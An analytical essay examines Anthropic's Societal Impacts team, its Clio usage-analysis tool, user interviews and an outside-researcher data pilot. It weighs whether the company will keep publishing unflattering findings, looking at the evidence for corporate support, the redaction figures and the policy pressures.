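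*How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* (2024), Best of AI's summary of the Platformer article, reports another worry, that other companies could use a tool like Clio to profile their customers. It also gives Anthropic's reply that openness about such tools reduces the risk. Tamkin and colleagues add that the underlying techniques were already widely available. They consulted civil society groups, restricted access to the tool and kept as little data as possible. They also listed Clio's lack of support for geographic analysis as a safeguard. By December 2025, however, Anthropic was tracking Claude's use by US state and around the world in its Economic Index, so that limit no longer held across all its usage research.

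These replies are a reasonable defence of Anthropic, but they do little to address what other companies might do. A firm that wanted to profile its customers could copy the clustering and skip the privacy steps, much as Anthropic skips some of them when it looks for spammers. Publishing the method at least lets the public know what to ask about.

### Advice, friendship and how to vote

McCain told Field that Clio doesn't show what happens after a chat ends, so researchers are "left to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be". This may not matter much for a debugging question, since the code either works or doesn't, but it matters far more for the uses Ganguli talked about in December 2025.

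Ganguli said that people were going to Claude "looking for advice, looking for friendship, looking for career coaching", and for help deciding how to vote or what to think about current conflicts, which he described as new. He thought the consequences could be large if Claude, Grok, ChatGPT or Gemini influenced people's decisions on matters of opinion. He also asked what it would mean to have "a machine with endless empathy you can basically just dump on".

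Ganguli told Field that his team had "only just started to uncover that mystery", and most of its earlier research had dealt with more clear-cut matters such as the labour market. Clio can show how many people ask Claude about an election, but not whether anyone changed their vote.

The Oxford group has since used Clio to study how people feel while using Claude. Its early results show that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and tended to push back when it refused or disagreed. The direction of influence is unclear, because a cheerful user may get a warmer reply. The results also cover users' feelings only during the conversations, and they rely on Claude's inferences from the text.

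Ganguli had promised to add surveys and interviews, and Anthropic moved quickly on the interviews. In December 2025 it introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts 10- to 15-minute interviews. Anthropic says it built the tool to complement its analysis of conversations. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic Interviewer Explores Claude Users’ Views About AI*, the project began with 1,250 people: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. A public pilot followed, which The Verge Today's *Anthropic will start using AI to interview its users* connected with the societal impacts team's plans for more social science.

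For one week that month, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk about their hopes and concerns. The study it published in March 2026 covered 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. One of them, a lawyer in Israel, used AI to save time reviewing contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. Clio would have recorded the contract review, but it took an interview to learn about the fear.

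Their size is of limited advantage because the participants were Claude users who chose to discuss AI with an AI, and they may well have been keener or more worried than most. They probably included few people who had tried Claude and given up. The lawyer's remark is evidence only of a fear of losing a skill. To find out whether Claude had weakened anyone's reading, researchers would have to test the same people more than once and compare them with people who didn't use it.

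For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may combine a participant's answers with aggregated summaries of how that person uses Claude, and may compare their answers across studies, which is a step towards following people over time. This is close to the mixture of methods Ganguli described. It also requires linking information about the same person, which Clio's research version was built to avoid.

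## Publishing unflattering findings from inside the company

Anthropic holds the conversations and interviews, so it also decides what the public learns from them. Ganguli responds to the worry this raises by saying that his team looks for "inconvenient truths", which Field explains as findings about AI that technology companies have an incentive not to publicize. Ganguli sees it as his job to find them and share them with both the world and Anthropic's leadership.

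Field quotes only those two words, so the definition is partly hers. Her main example is the discovery, made with Clio, that Anthropic's filters had missed a spam network and sexually explicit stories. Durmus's first paper at the company, on how chatbots like Claude can give opinions that "may not equitably represent diverse global perspectives", may be another example. Both concern faults in Anthropic's products.

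Ganguli gave Field three reasons for telling the truth: it is the right thing to do, the public deserves to know because the stakes for people are high, and candour "builds us trust with the public, with policymakers". His argument also assumes that the company has data outsiders lack, since otherwise outsiders could do the work themselves, and that Anthropic's leadership will let the team publish bad news.

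### Who can see the data

The assumption about data is mostly right. Axios noted in 2025 that only AI providers could see directly what people did with their tools. Anthropic made a similar point in 2026, saying that outside researchers can either read a company's published analyses, which often answer the company's questions rather than the researchers' own, or study public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use.

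But this only shows that somebody with access should publish, not that it should be an employee. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, recommended other routes in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), four months before the Clio paper came out. It said AI companies should include information about product use in their transparency reports, try larger data-sharing programmes with researchers, and build tools that let users donate their own usage data.

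An advantage of donation is that users, rather than the company, decide what to share. But someone who uses Claude to write spam is unlikely to donate the evidence, and many people would keep back their most personal conversations. A team inside the company can count those uses. This advantage of Ganguli's position probably matters most for the kind of finding he calls inconvenient.

The advantage is smaller for harms that appear after the conversation ends. If lawyers who use Claude get worse at reading contracts, a university could find that out with an ordinary experiment, without Anthropic's help.

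### What the public deserves to know

Few people would dispute that the public deserves to know how AI affects it, but a company sometimes has good reasons to withhold a finding, for instance when publishing it would help people get around the company's safeguards. Someone then has to decide what to leave out, and readers can't check that decision.

Suppose a team makes twelve findings in a year and its employer blocks the worst three. Readers see nine findings, some of them embarrassing, just as they would if the team had made only nine and published them all. So a record of unflattering papers shows that a company tolerates some embarrassment, but not how much.

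Ganguli told Field that his team was "just trying to say what we're seeing in the data". The team seems to care about not overstating its results. Its members talk about the "cone of uncertainty" when they are unsure of something, and they keep a traffic cone with googly eyes in the office as a reminder. This is a good habit that improves the papers the team publishes, but it doesn't address any that go unpublished.

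### Whether candour pays

Ganguli's claim that candour builds trust is in some tension with his idea of an inconvenient truth. If publishing bad news earns a company trust, the company has an incentive to publish it, and the news is less inconvenient than it seemed.

Field made the commercial case for publishing unflattering findings two days after her profile appeared, in *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. She said Anthropic's best-paying clients are businesses, governments and academic institutions, which don't want an unpredictable supplier handling their data and are more likely to choose a company that seems to have nothing to hide. Field thought Anthropic's executives cared about safety more than many people do, and that caring was "great for their bottom line".

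This helps to explain why the leadership has allowed the team's work, and it suggests where that tolerance might end. By the time the public read about the spam network, Anthropic had removed the accounts, and the research led the company to improve its detection of coordinated misuse. A finding that Claude made its business customers' staff worse at their jobs would be much harder to present as a reason to buy Claude, and the case for publishing it would rest almost entirely on Ganguli's moral reasons.

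Nilay Patel, the podcast's host, suspected that some of the apparently bad news was advertising. He said that a study predicting the world will need half as many lawyers is a way to market AI to law firms. That is a fair objection to some research on jobs, where a warning about the technology is also a claim about how good it is. It applies less to the Clio findings, because admitting that the filters missed things does little to promote the product.

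Field raised a different worry, that AI companies can point to their safety teams as proof that they regulate themselves and don't need the government to do it. She acknowledged that Anthropic had supported regulation more openly than some competitors. "Trust with policymakers" could mean that policymakers are better informed or that they leave the company alone, and Ganguli didn't say how he would tell the two apart. He also offered no evidence that publishing had made people trust Anthropic more.

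### Whether the leadership will keep allowing it

When Field pressed the team on whether executives would back research that made Anthropic look bad, Ganguli said, "I've never felt not supported by our executive or leadership team". He added that the team had always had full buy-in, "no matter what". He had given recruits a similar assurance when they wondered whether they would be freer to publish at a university.

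Ganguli is well placed to know because he talks to executives more than anyone else on the team, although he doesn't talk to Amodei regularly. McCain, whose account supports Ganguli's, said he was "pretty surprised" at how open the team could be about where Anthropic's safety systems were falling short. The published paper confirms this openness.

But these are employees talking about their employer, on a visit during which the company's press staff never left the journalist's side. Their accounts also cover only the team's findings so far. Field reports that members were unworried mostly because they had seen no tangible reason to worry. One would expect that if the leadership would publish anything, but also if the team had never brought it a result it badly wanted to bury. Ganguli's four years of support are consistent with both explanations, so they aren't enough evidence for "no matter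 what."

The most important reason for doubt is that the team's work is subject to Anthropic's approval, which Field contrasts with the universities and nonprofits most of its members came from. The company also refused to let her see the team's desks, or even a photograph of them with the screens redacted, but this probably means little, since most technology companies guard their workspaces.

The team is also small, with nine people at the time. On The Verge's podcast, Field suggested that its small size might help it avoid red tape. But most members told her they had far more ideas than time, and a company that disliked a line of research could prevent it without a ban by not hiring anyone to do it.

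Patel saw a precedent in Meta. In The Verge's introduction to the episode, he says that Meta repeatedly put resources into solving problems created by its own scale and unpredictable products, but the resources then dried up and the products "didn't really change to reflect what the research showed". If the comparison holds, slow neglect of the research is a greater concern at Anthropic than suppression of a paper. Outsiders would also find neglect harder to notice, because it can happen without anyone refusing anything.

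The team had less influence over products than freedom to publish. Field did not think the team had the authority to slow a release or insist on a change, however dramatic its findings. Most members wanted more influence, and Field understood that Mike Krieger, then the chief product officer, agreed with them. Anthropic now says the team's findings change Claude, though it gives no examples on the team's page.

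Field thought a particularly unwelcome report from the team could also strain Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It required AI companies selling to the government to keep their models free of what the order called ideological agendas. Anthropic had publicly opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. This angered David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Amodei then published a statement stressing how much the company and the administration agreed on.

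She also thought the team was less exposed than colleagues who work directly on Claude's answers, because it studied broad social trends and did not alter the chatbot's tone. That protection weakens as the team gains the influence it wants. An order about political bias poses little risk to a group that only counts how often people ask Claude about elections, but more to one that helps decide how Claude replies.

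Field concluded that the team could publish damaging material "at least right now", but she didn't know how long this would last. That seems about right. There is fairly good evidence that the team has been free to publish embarrassing results, but the evidence that this will continue is mostly Ganguli's confidence.

### "More eyes on this problem"

Outsiders would need to rely less on Ganguli's confidence if they could examine the data themselves. When Anthropic released the data behind the first Economic Index report in February 2025, he told Axios that "we'd love more eyes on this problem". The company planned to repeat the study every six months and hoped its competitors would release similar information.

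Researchers can use the published figures to redo the calculations and dispute the conclusions, but they can't analyze the conversations to answer new questions. If Anthropic never examined whether people regretted following Claude's advice, researchers can't find out from the figures.

The Societal Impacts team's 2026 pilot went further, because three outside groups wrote their own questions. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study used Clio on about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only the aggregated results.

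Anthropic's written agreements allowed it to review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise, the groups were free to publish, even if their findings were "inconvenient for Anthropic". They had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft. Anthropic then asked them to correct some of their descriptions of its tool, and left the conclusions to them.

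Before handing over the results, staff read every cluster description and held some back:

| Group | What it studied | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out the one question whose answers Anthropic removed entirely. Anthropic says the only other material it held back was descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. It shared most descriptions of what people misused Claude for, and gave the researchers a reason for each cluster it changed or removed.

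Two of the arrangements deserve some credit. The Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share, although legal and privacy staff reviewed the study designs. Under Anthropic's privacy rules, an unflattering result is not a privacy harm. The rules' own example is a cluster showing that many users want advice on cheating on their partners, which counts as a research finding. Without such a rule, a company could hide almost any embarrassing finding in the name of protecting its users.

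The outside groups therefore had in writing what, by Ganguli's account, his own staff have through the leadership's goodwill. Anthropic also released the exact outputs each group received, so others can check the groups' conclusions.

The pilot's independence was still limited. Anthropic picked groups it already knew and trusted, and it paid for running the studies. It left out conversations from its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the studies provide little evidence about what happens when an employer adopts Claude for its whole staff. "Confidential information" is also a broad ground for review, although Anthropic doesn't report removing any clusters on that basis.

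The early results are not especially awkward for the company either. Anthropic reports that the Stanford group found friction between people and Claude to be common but often productive, because it pushed people to clarify what they wanted. The Oxford group found that people's absorption, frustration and enjoyment followed much the same patterns as in everyday web browsing. METR's preliminary finding, that newer Claude models save people significantly more time than older ones, is favorable to Anthropic. Two of the three groups had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic described the pilot, so the groups may still publish something harsher, which would be the first real test of the promise.

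The data are also weakest as support for the most damaging kind of claim, that a harm is common. Anthropic strongly advises researchers not to treat the clusters as measurements of how often Claude misbehaves, because the descriptions tend to exaggerate problems and two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters. The advice is sound, but it means that a researcher who finds an alarming cluster can't simply report its size. Anthropic suggests measuring how common something is with fixed-answer questions, but the researcher has to think of those before the study runs.

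It is unclear how many more researchers will be able to take part. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive by its own standards. It has invited other researchers to register their interest while it works out whether it can expand the programme.

### Ganguli, Clark and Amodei on policy

Ganguli's colleagues make related arguments that are easily mistaken for his. Clark, not Ganguli, told Axios that society needs information about what AI is doing to the world, and that the industry should work out how to make itself "legible". Clark was talking about what AI companies in general owe the public. Ganguli's remark in the same article was a more modest invitation to other researchers.

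Amodei (2026) takes a different position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which says that transparency laws, export controls on chips and data collection on AI's effects on jobs were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. If he is right, even a perfectly candid societal impacts team would leave most of the work undone. Ganguli told Field that policymakers should get the truth, but the profile doesn't report him asking them for any particular law.

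Anthropic has still used his research in its policy work, for example by turning his 2022 paper on predictability into a policy memo. But the memo is a company document, so it is weak evidence of what he personally wants governments to do. The same is true of Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, which gives the company's motto as "show, don't tell" and describes a strategy of steadily releasing safety research. He would probably agree with that strategy, since it is close to what he told Field.

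Anthropic has also made an eight-minute video called *The Societal Impacts of AI*. The list of company videos accompanying Anthropic's *Affective Use of AI* gives the video's title and length but doesn't name the speakers, so it doesn't help separate Ganguli's views from his colleagues'.

Since March 2026, Anthropic has separated research from lobbying a little more clearly. It placed Ganguli's team in the Anthropic Institute, which is supposed to report "candidly" on what the company learns. A separate Public Policy team under Sarah Heck handles subjects on which Anthropic has already taken a position, such as export controls. This could protect the researchers from having to produce evidence for a position the company already holds. The separation is limited, though, because Clark, who leads the Institute, is a co-founder of Anthropic.

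### What has changed since he spoke

Ganguli gave his assurances about the leadership in late 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause AI development. Although that decision has no direct connection with his team's papers, it matters to his argument because the team's freedom also depends on the company keeping its word. Two months earlier, Field had said on The Verge's podcast that she had seen AI companies adjust their stated principles many times and didn't think there was anything they would never do.

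In October Anthropic filed to go public. Shareholders might have less patience with embarrassing research, because they could sell their shares after a bad report and executives would notice.

In November the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Years of publishing unflattering findings had evidently not won over the signatories. But their complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and a team that reports honestly on how people use Claude can do little to change that. Ganguli does not appear to have responded publicly to the statement, the filing or the dropped commitments.
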